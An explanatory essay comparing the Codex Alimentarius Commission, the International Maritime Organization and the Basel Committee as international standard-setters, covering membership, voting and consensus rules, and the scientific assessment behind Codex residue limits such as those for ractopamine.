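# Codex Alimentarius, the IMO and the Basel Committee Compared as Makers of International Technical Standards

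## What the three bodies are and what they regulate

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision are international bodies in which government officials write technical rules for industries that cross borders. Codex deals with food, the IMO with merchant shipping, and the Basel Committee with banks. None of them can fine a company or shut down a factory. National authorities do that under national law, so a rule from any of these bodies has practical effect only once governments have adopted it domestically.

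### Codex and food

"Codex Alimentarius" means "food code" and is strictly the name of a collection of texts, which the Codex Alimentarius Commission writes. The idea came from Hans Frenzel, an Austrian food minister after the Second World War, who wanted a common code for Europe. A European council took up the work in 1958 and soon proposed handing it to two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), according to Codex Alimentarius' *History*. FAO's governing conference created the Commission in 1961, under an article of FAO's constitution that FAO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission* still lists as the Commission's legal basis. WHO's assembly approved it in 1963, and the Commission held its first meeting in Rome that year. Cahill, Wearne and Heilandt, in *Sixty years of standard setting*, count thirty countries and sixteen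 international organizations at the start.

The Commission's statutes, reproduced in FAO's *The Commission*, give it two purposes, to protect consumers' health and to ensure fair practices in the food trade. These purposes can conflict. A country that sets a very low limit for a drug residue in beef may be protecting its consumers or its cattle farmers, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

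Codex now has 189 members: 188 countries and the European Union. Governments choose the delegates. Under the Codex Alimentarius rules of procedure, delegates to the drafting committees should as far as possible be specialists in the field, and FAO and WHO supply the secretariat from their own staff. Many of the standards cover ordinary foods and ingredients. In July 2026 the Commission adopted standards for vanilla, coriander and baker's yeast, and a regional standard for quick-frozen dumplings, according to *Codex Alimentarius*, a summary of the session by the law firm Keller and Heckman. Henderson (2026), in *Codex Adopts Internationally Harmonized Precautionary Allergen Labeling at CAC49*, reported that the Commission also adopted guidelines on precautionary allergen labels, such as "may contain nuts".

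The texts that governments dispute are mostly numbers. A maximum residue limit (MRL) is the highest concentration of a pesticide or veterinary drug residue that a standard permits in a food. If the limit for an insecticide on apples were 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, a crate that tested at 0.8 would fail. Codex Alimentarius' *Maximum Residue Limits (MRLs)* ties the pesticide limit to correct use on the farm, and residues must be as low as possible as well as safe. The crate at 0.8 therefore suggests that someone sprayed too much or too late, but the apples may still be harmless to eat, because the limit is not the point at which food becomes poisonous.

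Codex texts are voluntary, but they become law when a country writes them into its own legislation. A member of the Codex secretariat, quoted in FoodNavigator's *Codex Alimentarius*, gave the example of the text on HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), which many countries have made law. HACCP is a method in which a food business identifies the steps where contamination could get in and then monitors them. According to Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex*, Codex texts are also the benchmark for food safety under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, and a country with stricter rules may have to justify them scientifically.

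### The IMO and shipping

Governments had been making treaties on safety at sea since the mid-nineteenth century, but had no permanent body to oversee them. A 1948 conference in Geneva agreed to create one. The founding convention took effect only in 1958, and the new organization met the following year as the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, a name it kept until 1982. Under the *Convention on the International Maritime Organization* (1948), its purpose is to encourage "the highest practicable standards" of safety, navigation and pollution control.

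The IMO is also formally allowed to look into unfair business practices by shipping companies, but in practice it stays out of commercial matters because several states made clear when they joined that they would not accept interference there, according to the Nautical Institute's *The IMO*. Its work is mainly technical. The IMO is a United Nations agency with 176 member states and around 300 staff in London, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. Government delegations do most of the technical work in two committees open to every member, one for safety and one for the marine environment.

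The main treaty on ship safety is the IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*. Governments adopted the first SOLAS in 1914, after the Titanic sank. The IMO's first task was to produce a new version, which it finished in 1960. The current version took effect in 1980. It sets minimum standards for building, equipping and operating ships. A passenger ship, for instance, must have enough watertight compartments to stay afloat and stable after a specified amount of hull damage. Other chapters cover fire protection, lifeboats, radio equipment and dangerous cargoes, and one requires the company that runs the ship to have a safety management system, meaning documented and audited procedures for operating safely.

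The IMO turned to pollution later, after the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled 120,000 tonnes of oil in 1967. It sought to prevent such accidents and to address the routine washing out of cargo tanks and dumping of engine-room waste, which put more pollution into the sea by tonnage than accidents did. This work led to the IMO's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL)*, which governments adopted in 1973. It had still not taken effect when a run of tanker accidents in 1976 and 1977 prompted them to add a protocol, and the combined treaty came into force in October 1983. Its six annexes cover oil, liquid chemicals in bulk, harmful goods in packages, sewage, garbage and air pollution. Some of the rules specify distances from shore and permitted concentrations, while others are simple, such as the complete ban on throwing plastic into the sea.

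These conventions bind the states that join them. For example, a tanker may belong to a Greek company, fly the Liberian flag and call at Rotterdam. Liberia, where the ship is registered, is the flag state. It is primarily responsible for ensuring that the ship meets the rules and for issuing the certificates that prove it. Liberia runs an open registry, which means that it registers ships whose owners have no other tie to the country. The Netherlands is the port state. Under port state control, its inspectors may board the tanker if they have clear grounds to think that it falls well short of SOLAS, and can keep it in port.

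A weakness of this arrangement is that a shipowner can choose a lax flag. IMO's *Implementation, Control and Coordination* reports highly significant differences in accident and detention rates between flags with a well-staffed maritime administration and flags without one.

### The Basel Committee and bank capital

In June 1974 Bankhaus Herstatt, a small West German bank that traded currencies around the world, collapsed. Other banks took large losses and the currency markets stayed unsettled for months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations backgrounder *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*. At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up a standing committee of bank supervisors. Its first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, settled how home and host countries should share the supervision of a bank's foreign branches. The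 worry was that some banks would otherwise go unsupervised.

The Basel Committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all of them central banks or banking supervisors rather than states. The Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists four from the United States. Germany sends a member of its central bank's executive board and the head of banking supervision at its financial regulator, according to the Bundesbank's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*. The secretariat is based at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, and most of its professional staff are on loan from member institutions.

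The Committee is best known for its rules on bank capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not owe to depositors or ordinary lenders: mainly what shareholders have put in, plus the profits the bank has kept. A bank that has lent out 100 million, using 92 million of deposits and 8 million of capital, can lose 8 million on bad loans before its depositors are in danger. (People often picture capital as cash in a vault. The bank in this example has lent it all out.)

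Some assets are riskier than others, so a bank multiplies each one by a risk weight before comparing the total with its capital. Suppose a bank holds 100 million each of government bonds, mortgages and company loans, with weights of 0%, 50% and 100%. (The weights are for illustration.) Its risk-weighted assets are then

0 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 + 1 × 100 = 150 million,

and a rule that capital must equal 8% of risk-weighted assets requires 12 million. If 9 million of the bank's capital is common equity, the highest-quality kind, its CET1 ratio (for "common equity tier 1") is 9/150, or 6%.

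The capital requirement and the CET1 ratio depend heavily on the risk weights. If the bank uses its own statistical model, and the model assigns the mortgages a weight of 20%, then with the same loans its risk-weighted assets fall to 120 million, the requirement drops to 9.6 million and the CET1 ratio rises to 7.5%.

This calculation explains much of the Committee's later history. Basel I, the 1988 accord, followed the Latin American debt crisis and set the 8% minimum, to apply by the end of 1992. Its aims were to strengthen the banking system and to stop differences between national capital rules from giving some countries' banks a competitive advantage. A 1996 amendment first allowed banks to use internal models, initially only for market risk, the risk of losses when prices move. Basel II, published in 2004, was meant to make capital requirements follow risk more closely, and supervisors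 had to approve more of the banks' own methods.

Banks entered the financial crisis of 2007–09 with too much debt and too little ready cash. By its peak, many people had stopped believing the ratios banks reported, and the Basel Committee found in its own analyses that banks' calculations of risk-weighted assets varied to a worrying degree. Basel III, agreed in 2010, required more common equity and added a leverage ratio, which compares capital with all of a bank's assets without weighting them by risk. A final set of reforms in 2017 added the output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models.

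The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force. The Basel Committee (2018) states in its charter that it has no "formal supranational authority" and relies on its members' commitments, including one to put the standards into domestic rules on time.

### The three side by side

| | Legal basis | Members | Decision rule | Legal force | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Codex** | Decision of the FAO Conference (1961), with WHO approval (1963) | 188 countries and the EU | Majority of votes cast, if it comes to a vote | Voluntary until a country writes the text into its law | National food authorities; use as a benchmark in WTO disputes |
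| **IMO** | Treaty of 1948 | 176 states | Members vote; SOLAS amendments then take effect on a set date unless enough parties object | Conventions bind the states that join them | Flag state certificates; port state inspection and detention |
| **Basel Committee** | Decision of the G10 central bank governors (1974); its own charter | 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Consensus | None | National bank supervisors; published peer reviews of members' rules |

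The column on legal force is a poor guide to how much the rules matter. Virtually every country with internationally active banks introduced Basel I, although no treaty required it and most of those countries had no seat on the Committee. SOLAS binds its parties, but some lack the surveyors to enforce it.

All three differ from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), probably the body most people think of when they hear "international standard". ISO is a non-governmental organization whose members are the national standards bodies of 173 countries. Companies cannot join, but their employees take part through the national bodies, each of which decides how to participate in ISO's more than 250 technical committees. Most of the people who draft standards in these committees are practitioners. They number around 100,000, according to an ISO membership manual, and come from industry,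 government, consumer groups, universities and elsewhere. Many cover their own expenses, which presumably favours employers with money to spare.

ISO and the Basel Committee both work by consensus, but they differ in who drafts the rules and what those drafters can promise. A representative on the Basel Committee should have the authority to commit the central bank or supervisor that sent them, and that institution will later apply the rule to banks. An engineer on an ISO committee has no comparable power over anyone.

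### Four points of comparison, and the interest from AI

Anyone who wants to copy one of these bodies has to consider, among other things, how demanding its standards are and how much access it gives industry. A standard can be a floor that states may freely exceed or a ceiling that they must justify exceeding. Basel standards are explicitly minimums, whereas Codex standards can work partly as ceilings because of the WTO. Industry access also varies a great deal. Codex has 246 observer organizations, which may attend and speak but not vote, according to FAO (2026), and the IMO gives 85 international non-governmental organizations consultative status. The Basel Committee takes written comments on its drafts, normally for 90 days.

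Speed matters because industries change while officials negotiate. MARPOL took ten years to enter into force after adoption, and Basel II took almost six years to prepare. The last point is national implementation, meaning what governments do with a rule after agreeing to it.

People designing rules for artificial intelligence have begun to study such bodies because they face a similar problem. Private companies are building the technology, and someone in one country can use a system developed in another to do harm in a third. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) grew out of an October 2023 workshop with experts on older institutions. It has case studies on civil aviation, nuclear energy, particle physics, climate science and finance (including the Basel Committee), but not on food or shipping. Microsoft concluded that it was less useful to ask which institution AI governance should copy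 than to ask which institutional functions it needs, such as setting common standards or building scientific consensus. That seems sensible, though Microsoft is hardly neutral, since it develops and sells AI and would be subject to any such body's rules.

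## Who may join and how decisions are taken

Under the Codex Alimentarius rules of procedure, a member of FAO or WHO only has to notify the head of either agency that it wants to join. The IMO is nearly as open. A UN member joins by becoming a party to the *Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, and any other state needs the approval of two-thirds of the existing members. Members do not need to own ships or have a coast, and landlocked Mongolia belongs. In practice, both bodies admit only states on the UN's list, so Taiwan, home of the container line Evergreen, is in neither.

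Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee chooses its members by recommending candidates to its oversight body, the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, taking into account how much a country's banks matter to international financial stability. Luxembourg, which has fewer than a million people but many banks, has a seat. South Africa is the only African member. Hong Kong has its own seat on the Committee, but at the IMO it is only an associate member, one of three listed in IMO's *Member States, IGOs and NGOs*, and has no vote. Nigeria, Ghana and Vietnam belong to the Basel Consultative Group, where supervisors from non-member countries hear about new initiatives early and can comment on them.

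A selective body such as the Basel Committee can also shut a member out. The Committee still lists Russia's central bank, but the Bank for International Settlements has suspended the central bank's access to all meetings. Russia keeps its vote at the IMO, where other governments could only decline to elect it to the 40-member Council. They did so in November 2025 after a British campaign, as Marine Link reported in *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025). The Council runs the organization between assemblies but cannot make recommendations to governments on safety or pollution, according to IMO's *Council Members*. Russia therefore probably lost more prestige than influence over ship rules.

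### Majorities and tonnage

The Codex Commission has to try for consensus before it adopts a standard, and may vote only if that fails. Votes on standards are rare, the best known being the narrow ones on growth hormones for cattle and on the feed additive ractopamine. Each member then has one vote, and a majority of the votes cast is enough. (For a regional standard, such as the one for dumplings, only the region's own members vote.)

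The Codex quorum is low, at a majority of the members attending the session, provided that this is at least a fifth of the whole membership. If 100 members attend, slightly fewer than in November 2025 according to COLEAD's *Looking back at the 48th Codex Alimentarius Commission*, 51 in the room make a quorum. In that case, 26 votes can adopt a standard for all 189 members. The European Union casts as many votes as it has member states present, up to 27, so at such low attendance it could adopt the standard alone. This is an extreme case, but a country that does not attend is taking a real risk.

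At the IMO, too, each member has one vote, and a simple majority settles ordinary questions, such as the October 2025 decision to put off new rules on shipping emissions. Changing a treaty takes more than a simple majority. The parties to SOLAS vote on its amendments, whether or not they belong to the IMO. At least a third of all parties must be present, and two-thirds of those present and voting must approve. SOLAS had 162 parties in 2016, so 54 had to be present, and 36 of them could adopt an amendment.

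Parties that dislike the result can still block it by objecting, and the size of their fleets matters. According to IMO's *Conventions*, an amendment to most of the technical annexes fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. New treaties usually have to meet a tonnage requirement too. SOLAS could take effect only once 25 states with half the world's tonnage had joined. The convention on ballast water, which ships carry for stability and which can spread foreign species, needed 30 states with 35% of tonnage. At one point 47 states had ratified it, but it was still not in force because their fleets came to at most 34.56%, as PortNews reported. The tonnage requirement was met when Finland joined in September 2016. Panama, which then had about 18% of the world's tonnage under its flag, joined the following month.

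Tonnage here means ships on a country's register, whoever owns them. Governments fought over this at the start. Under the original *Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, members elected the safety committee, and most of its seats were for the "largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 they passed over Liberia and Panama, which had the third and eighth largest registered fleets, arguing that the real owners lived elsewhere. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960, by nine votes to five, that registration was what counted. The committee has since opened to all members, but the tonnage rules still go by registration. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register over two-fifths of world tonnage together, which brings three small countries close to a veto.

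### Consensus in Basel, and the deal behind it

The Basel Committee takes decisions by consensus, which its charter does not define. Because there is no vote, the distinction between members and observers is less clear. The European Commission is formally an observer, a status that the book chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* calls equivalent in practice to membership. Consensus also allows a determined minority to delay decisions. European members thought the output floor too costly for their banks, and the final Basel III package came about a year late, in December 2017.

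Agreement can also follow heavy pressure, as it did before the 1988 accord. After the debt crisis of 1982, the US Congress told regulators to make banks hold more capital, and American banks complained that they would lose business to Japanese rivals, which held much less. The regulators took the matter to the Basel Committee. Talks stalled there, largely because members could not agree on what counted as capital. West Germany wanted to count little beyond shareholders' equity, while Japanese banks relied on unrealized gains on shares they had held for decades.

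Paul Volcker, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, went to the Bank of England, and in January 1987 the US banking agencies and the Bank announced a joint proposal with a shared definition of capital and common risk weights. Other governments understood that foreign banks wanting to open or expand in New York or London might have to meet it too, and no large international bank could give up both cities. Japan joined the talks within months. The Basel Committee published a common proposal in December 1987, and the central bank governors approved the accord in July 1988. In return for Japan's agreement, the accord let banks count 45% of their unrealized gains on shares towards the second, lower tier of capital.

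Political scientists disagree about what kind of bargain this was. *Supervising International Banks* (Kapstein 1991) gives weight both to Anglo-American market power and to a growing view among central bankers that banks had too little capital. *Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors 1998) is more cynical, arguing that American politicians wanted tougher rules without handicapping American banks, and that an international accord moved part of the cost onto Japanese banks. Japan's concession fits either account. The timing counts against crediting the accord to expert discussion alone, since years of discussion had produced little before two members acted outside the committee.

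### Enlargement and the case for clubs

Until 2009 the Basel Committee's members came from 13 jurisdictions, all of them rich. The financial crisis discredited this arrangement. The crisis had started in American and European banks, under rules that their own supervisors had largely written, and any reform that left out China, India or Brazil would have had large gaps. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20, which includes the big emerging economies, called on the financial standard-setters to review their membership. During 2009 the Committee admitted the rest of the G20's member countries, along with Hong Kong and Singapore, which brought the total to 27 jurisdictions. The European Union became the 28th in 2014, as the European Central Bank was taking over supervision of the euro area's largest banks.

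Naím's *Minilateralism* (2009) argues for involving the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem. Bank supervisors seem to suit this approach because they know the business, deal with one another for years and worry about the same kind of failure. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) makes a separate argument about the order in which countries join. Suppose five countries are willing to accept capital requirements of 10%, 10%, 9%, 6% and 4%. If all five must agree, they end up at 4%. If the first three settle on 9% and then let others join, the other two must choose between accepting 9% and staying out, and staying out may harm them.

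Basel's history supports the sequence argument more than the claim that small groups are quick. The Committee took almost six years to produce Basel II with 13 member jurisdictions, and less than two to produce the stricter Basel III with 27. A banking crisis makes agreement more urgent, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows no obvious sign that the new members slowed the Committee down or softened its rules. They had joined a body whose basic method was already settled, much as Downs and colleagues would expect.

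The objection to clubs such as the Basel Committee is that outsiders live under rules they had no part in writing. Claessens, Underhill and Zhang (2008), in *The Political Economy of Basle II*, argued that the G10 supervisors and large international banks had shaped that accord, and that poor countries would face costlier foreign loans as a result. Countries outside the Committee are also less free to decline its rules than the word "voluntary" suggests. Jones (2020), in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, found regulators in such countries adopting complex Basel rules partly to reassure foreign investors and supervisors, even where simpler rules would have suited their banks better.

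Would a seat have helped them? Drezner (2007), in *All Politics Is Global*, gives reasons for doubt. He defines great powers by the size of their home markets, which in practice means the United States and the European Union, and argues that what they want determines the outcome:

| | Other countries want much the same | Other countries want something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Harmonized standards | Club standards |
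| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards | Sham standards |

Club standards are those the great powers write in a small forum and then press on everyone else. Sham standards exist on paper, but nobody enforces them. In Drezner's account, the choice of forum depends on how interests line up, so great powers that agree with each other but expect resistance will take the matter to a club. Drezner's main example of club standards was finance. Genetically modified food was a case of rival standards, since the United States and the EU each promoted its own approach, and a universal food body did not bring them together.

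The theory fits 1987 well if we use London's importance as a financial centre in place of the size of the British market. It fits the IMO less well, because Liberia has a tiny home market but its open registry gives it great weight in the tonnage count.

### Who turns up at Codex

A Codex member that cannot send a delegation gets little benefit from its right to vote. COLEAD, which supports farm exporters in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific, put attendance at the Commission's annual plenary in November 2025 at more than 100 countries. The figure is imprecise, but it suggests that roughly 80 members did not attend. Most of the drafting happens earlier, in specialist committees that usually draw fewer delegations and meet in their host countries. The papers for a Commission session are due about two months ahead, which is not long for a ministry where one person handles Codex along with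 other work.

FAO and WHO set up the Codex Trust Fund in 2003 to help poorer countries take part in Codex. Until 2015 it mostly paid for travel, and it funded more than 2,000 delegates from these countries to attend meetings. Since 2016 it has given multi-year grants to build up the national offices that read the drafts, consult ministries and farmers, and prepare a position. FAO and WHO seem to have accepted that air fares were only part of the problem, because a delegate without instructions or data can attend a meeting and have nothing to say.

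Some countries prepare together. According to FAO, Arab and Near Eastern officials held the 50th and 51st of their joint meetings to prepare for the July 2026 session. Poorer regions also propose work of their own. The regional committee for Africa, for example, has proposed a standard for boiled and dried fish, according to FAO's *48th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission (CAC48) tackles key food safety* (2025). The Commission's current chair, Allan Azegele, is Kenyan. All this is evidence that these countries have a say in the agenda, but weaker evidence that they influence the disputed residue limits, where a country needs toxicologists and field data to make its case.

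### The American seat after the exit from WHO

The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Before the withdrawal took effect, the food-law scholar Neal Fortin wrote in *What a U.S. withdrawal from the WHO means for its participation* that it was unclear whether Americans could still take part in Codex. He thought the order to stop dealing with WHO might extend to Codex meetings, and expected the EU, China and Russia to gain influence if it did.

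The United States kept its seat in Codex because it is still a member of FAO. Codex Alimentarius' *Who we are* gives the condition for joining as membership of FAO *or* WHO. In NASDA's *Coalition letter encouraging continued U.S. membership in FAO*, a coalition of American farm and food groups urged the government to stay in FAO, largely to keep American influence over food standards. FAO was not among the 66 international organizations the White House named to leave in January 2026, as Agri-Pulse reported in *White House says US leaving dozens of international organizations*.

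American officials have continued to take part in Codex much as before. Two weeks after the exit, the US Codex Office confirmed in a notice that the United States would host the committee on veterinary drug residues in Minneapolis that March and attend "as a member country of Codex". In July the Commission took up labelling guidelines that the United States had proposed. IBFAN, which campaigns on infant feeding, warns against them in *Labelling guidelines pushed by the USA risk child health and survival* (2026).

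The United States' withdrawal from WHO has changed the funding of Codex more than the voting. FAO and WHO fund Codex from their regular budgets, and the United States now contributes only to FAO's. President Trump has left open the possibility of further withdrawals. If the United States also left FAO, it would lose the basis for its Codex membership, but under the Codex rules it could ask to be invited as an observer.

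## How Codex separates scientific assessment from political decision

Codex leaves risk assessment, the scientific estimate of how likely and how serious a harm is, mainly to expert groups that FAO and WHO convene. Member states handle risk management, deciding what to do about that estimate. The Codex Alimentarius Commission set out this division in its working principles. Experts calculate residue limits, and member states' delegates vote on them. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) has assessed veterinary drug residues since the late 1980s, and the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) assesses pesticide residues.

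The drug ractopamine is a good example because JECFA published its calculations and the member states then split almost evenly. Farmers add it to pig and cattle feed in the last weeks before slaughter to increase lean meat. It is a beta-agonist, like some common asthma drugs, and a large enough dose makes the human heart beat faster.

### From six volunteers to a daily intake

JECFA first looks for the highest dose that has no relevant effect. For ractopamine it relied on a study of six human volunteers, according to its 2004 assessment, available on IPCS INCHEM, an online library of chemical safety reports. The volunteers took single doses 48 hours apart, rising from 67 to 597 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, while researchers monitored their hearts. At 200 micrograms and above, some felt their hearts pounding. The researchers measured minor changes at 133 micrograms and none at 67.

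JECFA then divided the no-effect dose by a safety factor. It used 10 because people differ in sensitivity, and a further 5 to protect especially sensitive people and to allow for the small sample:

67 ÷ (10 × 5) = 1.34 micrograms per kilogram,

which it rounded down to 1. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. JECFA writes it as a range, 0 to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight. A person who weighs 60 kg may therefore take in up to 60 micrograms a day.

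### From the daily intake to limits for meat

JECFA based its limits for pork on the residues in pigs that had eaten the highest recommended dose and gone to slaughter 12 hours after their last feed, rather than working backwards from those 60 micrograms. According to FAO, kidneys from these pigs contained an average of 27.6 micrograms per kilogram, with a standard deviation of 22.1. JECFA took roughly the mean plus three standard deviations, so that almost any correctly treated pig would pass. That gave limits of 90 micrograms per kilogram for kidney and 40 for liver. Muscle and fat contained so little that JECFA set their limits at 10, twice the lowest concentration it expected ordinary laboratories to measure reliably.

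JECFA then compared the ractopamine limits with the acceptable daily intake, assuming that a person eats half a kilogram of meat and offal every day, all of it at the limit. Laboratories test for ractopamine itself, but liver and kidney also contain substances that the animal's body makes from it. To include these, JECFA multiplied the figure for liver by 5 and the figure for kidney by 6.

| Food | Limit (micrograms per kg) | Eaten per day (kg) | Multiplier | Intake (micrograms) |
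|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 10 | 0.30 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Liver | 40 | 0.10 | 5 | 20.0 |
| Kidney | 90 | 0.05 | 6 | 27.0 |
| Fat | 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | | **50.5** |

The total is 84% of the permitted 60 micrograms, so the limits passed. This test is very cautious for most people. When JECFA repeated it in 2006 using typical residues instead of the maximum ones, the intake fell to 9 micrograms.

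JECFA's standard diet for estimating intake is less cautious for people who eat a lot of offal. In 2009 China objected that lungs, stomachs and intestines are important foods there, and submitted three feeding studies of its own. JECFA's *Evaluation of data on ractopamine residues in pig tissues* (2010) used the study from Wuhan, which had found the highest residues, and estimated a ractopamine intake of about 31 micrograms a day from the standard diet. It then replaced the liver and kidney in that diet with 200 grams of kidney, an amount near the top of what Chinese kidney eaters reported, and the estimate rose to about 61 micrograms. In a simulation of 80 years on this diet, intake exceeded the acceptable daily level on about half of all days. With 300 grams of lung in place of the liver and kidney, estimated intake exceeded that level in two of the three Chinese studies.

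JECFA did not change its recommended limits. This is defensible, since few people eat 200 grams of kidney every day for life, and slightly exceeding an intake that includes a safety factor of 50 is unlikely to hurt anyone. Still, the standard diet was an assumption that fit some countries better than others. JECFA has since adopted a method that estimates exposure separately for the general population, children and infants. For ivermectin, a drug against parasites, it estimated exposure at 15% of the acceptable daily intake for children and 9% for the general population.

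### When the states disagreed

A Codex draft goes through up to eight steps, ending with adoption by the Commission. Disputes over limits for veterinary drugs have mostly concerned drugs that make healthy animals grow faster or give more milk. In 1995 the Commission adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The European Union, which banned such hormones, opposed the limits and later had to defend its ban at the WTO.

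The proposed limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that farmers inject into dairy cows to raise their milk yield, reached the last step in the same year and stayed there. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), opponents cited the cows' health and welfare and the possibility that the hormone's use would add to antibiotic resistance. The United States and others replied that these matters were outside Codex's mandate and that no food safety issue remained. The Commission asked JECFA for another review in 2012 but again held the limits back in 2015.

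The ractopamine limits had been at the last step for two years when the Commission met in July 2012. More debate changed nobody's position, and Ghana asked for a vote. The EU asked for a secret ballot, which the Commission approved by 92 to 41. It then decided by 68 to 64 to vote on adoption, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports that seven members abstained. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada, because a Codex limit makes it easier to challenge countries that refuse the meat.

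At the same session, members argued over whether JECFA should assess zilpaterol, a related drug for cattle. The EU and others said that an assessment would waste time and money, since they would block consensus on any resulting limit. The United States answered that nobody should judge a drug before the scientists had assessed it. FAO's legal counsel pointed out that Codex had always sent JECFA the drugs that met its criteria, and zilpaterol met them, so it went on the list for assessment.

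JECFA set a very low acceptable daily intake for zilpaterol, 0 to 0.04 micrograms per kilogram, because small doses gave people a slight tremor. According to FAO, it at first declined to recommend any residue limits because it lacked data on residues in liver and kidney. After it received the data and proposed limits, the dispute moved to the Commission. In 2022 the members voted to advance the limits but refused to skip the remaining steps, according to the University of Reading (2022). A year later they adopted the limits by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions.

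By then almost everyone accepted JECFA's assessment, according to the food regulation specialist Leprêtre (2024), though Thailand and some others wanted limits for more organs. As a late compromise, the United Kingdom, with China's support, proposed a footnote under which countries would trade meat from treated cattle only by mutual agreement. Other members feared that such notes would create second-class standards. Some developing countries that did not permit the drug still wanted the limits so that they could test imported beef against them.

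### "Other legitimate factors"

The *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science*, which the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted in 1995, require Codex to base its standards on sound scientific analysis and to consider, where appropriate, "other legitimate factors" that bear on consumers' health or fair trade. A further statement concerns the usefulness of food labels. Under the last statement, members that agree on how much health protection is necessary but differ on other matters may abstain from accepting the standard "without necessarily preventing the decision by Codex".

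The United States reads the second statement narrowly. In its view, if JECFA has found residues within the limits safe, Codex should adopt the limits, and countries that dislike growth promoters for other reasons can decline to use the standard. The EU reads the statement more broadly. It holds that consumers' rejection of a farming practice or concern for animal welfare can be a good reason to have no world standard, particularly where half the members object.

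Later criteria favour the American side. Under them, Codex should consider only factors that members can accept worldwide (or across a region, for a regional standard), and those factors must not affect the scientific basis of the analysis. Claims about economic interests need supporting figures. Dislike of growth promoters is widespread, but the big meat exporters do not share it, so it does not meet the requirement of worldwide acceptance.

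The provision on abstaining is a weaker argument than it looks, because a country that declines a Codex standard may still have to defend its stricter rule at the WTO. The provision also applies only when members agree on the necessary level of protection, and they did not agree over ractopamine. USDA said the opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns rather than science. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), issued after the vote, attributed the EU's opposition to outstanding safety concerns. Both accounts are probably partly true.

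In 2019 the Commission's executive committee drew up terms of reference for a sub-committee on applying the principles (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2019). The resulting guidance came with a decision tree for meeting chairs. In 2023, at the session that adopted the zilpaterol limits, the Commission put the guidance on hold until chairs had more experience.

### Judgments inside the assessment

Consumers International's *The Role of Science and "Other Factors" in Codex Decisions* (1998) disputes the assumption in both readings that science and values can be separated. The consumer federation supported the principles, including the demand for sound science, but argued that assessors make value judgments throughout their work when they decide which risks to examine, which studies to believe and how much doubt to tolerate. It also pointed out that an expert group that recommends a residue limit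 has already judged how much protection people should have, which states are supposed to decide.

Ractopamine bears this out. JECFA had heart studies on three species, and the no-effect doses were 125 micrograms per kilogram in monkeys, 67 in people and only 2 in dogs. It judged that monkeys predicted the human response better than dogs did, and based the intake on the human study. Had it used the dogs, with the same safety factor of 50, the acceptable daily intake would have been 0.04 micrograms per kilogram, or 2.4 micrograms a day for a 60 kg person. The standard diet in the table above would exceed that about twenty times over. JECFA had a case for setting the dogs aside, since it had direct evidence from people and dogs seem unusually sensitive to this kind of drug. (The next dose the dogs received was 50 micrograms, so their real threshold may also be well above 2.)

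The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks for the EU, would not use the human study either. Its *Opinion on safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009) concluded that the study could not support an acceptable daily intake. It also rejected using a larger safety factor to compensate, because the uncertainty was so great that any figure would be more or less arbitrary. EFSA reported that the veterinary committee of the EU's medicines agency fully agreed. So one expert body had judged the study of six volunteers usable with a wide safety margin, and EFSA judged it too weak to use at all. They disagreed largely about how much evidence is enough, which toxicology alone cannot determine.

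The separation is still worth having. Because JECFA publishes its steps, China could challenge the diet and EFSA could challenge the volunteer study, and outsiders can see what each challenge would change. But a government that votes against a JECFA limit is not necessarily voting against science. The American complaint was much stronger in the zilpaterol case, because most opponents had accepted the assessment.

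### The experts and their data

FAO and WHO recruit JECFA's members through public calls for experts. WHO looks mainly for toxicologists and FAO for specialists in residues. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of a government or an employer. They must declare interests that bear on the work, such as jobs, consultancies, research money and shareholdings, and the agencies can exclude anyone with a conflict from a discussion or from the committee. None of the five members who reviewed the Chinese studies in 2010 came from Asia, although the question was largely about Asian diets. They were a professor at Imperial College London, two scientists from French laboratories, and consultants from Germany and the United States.

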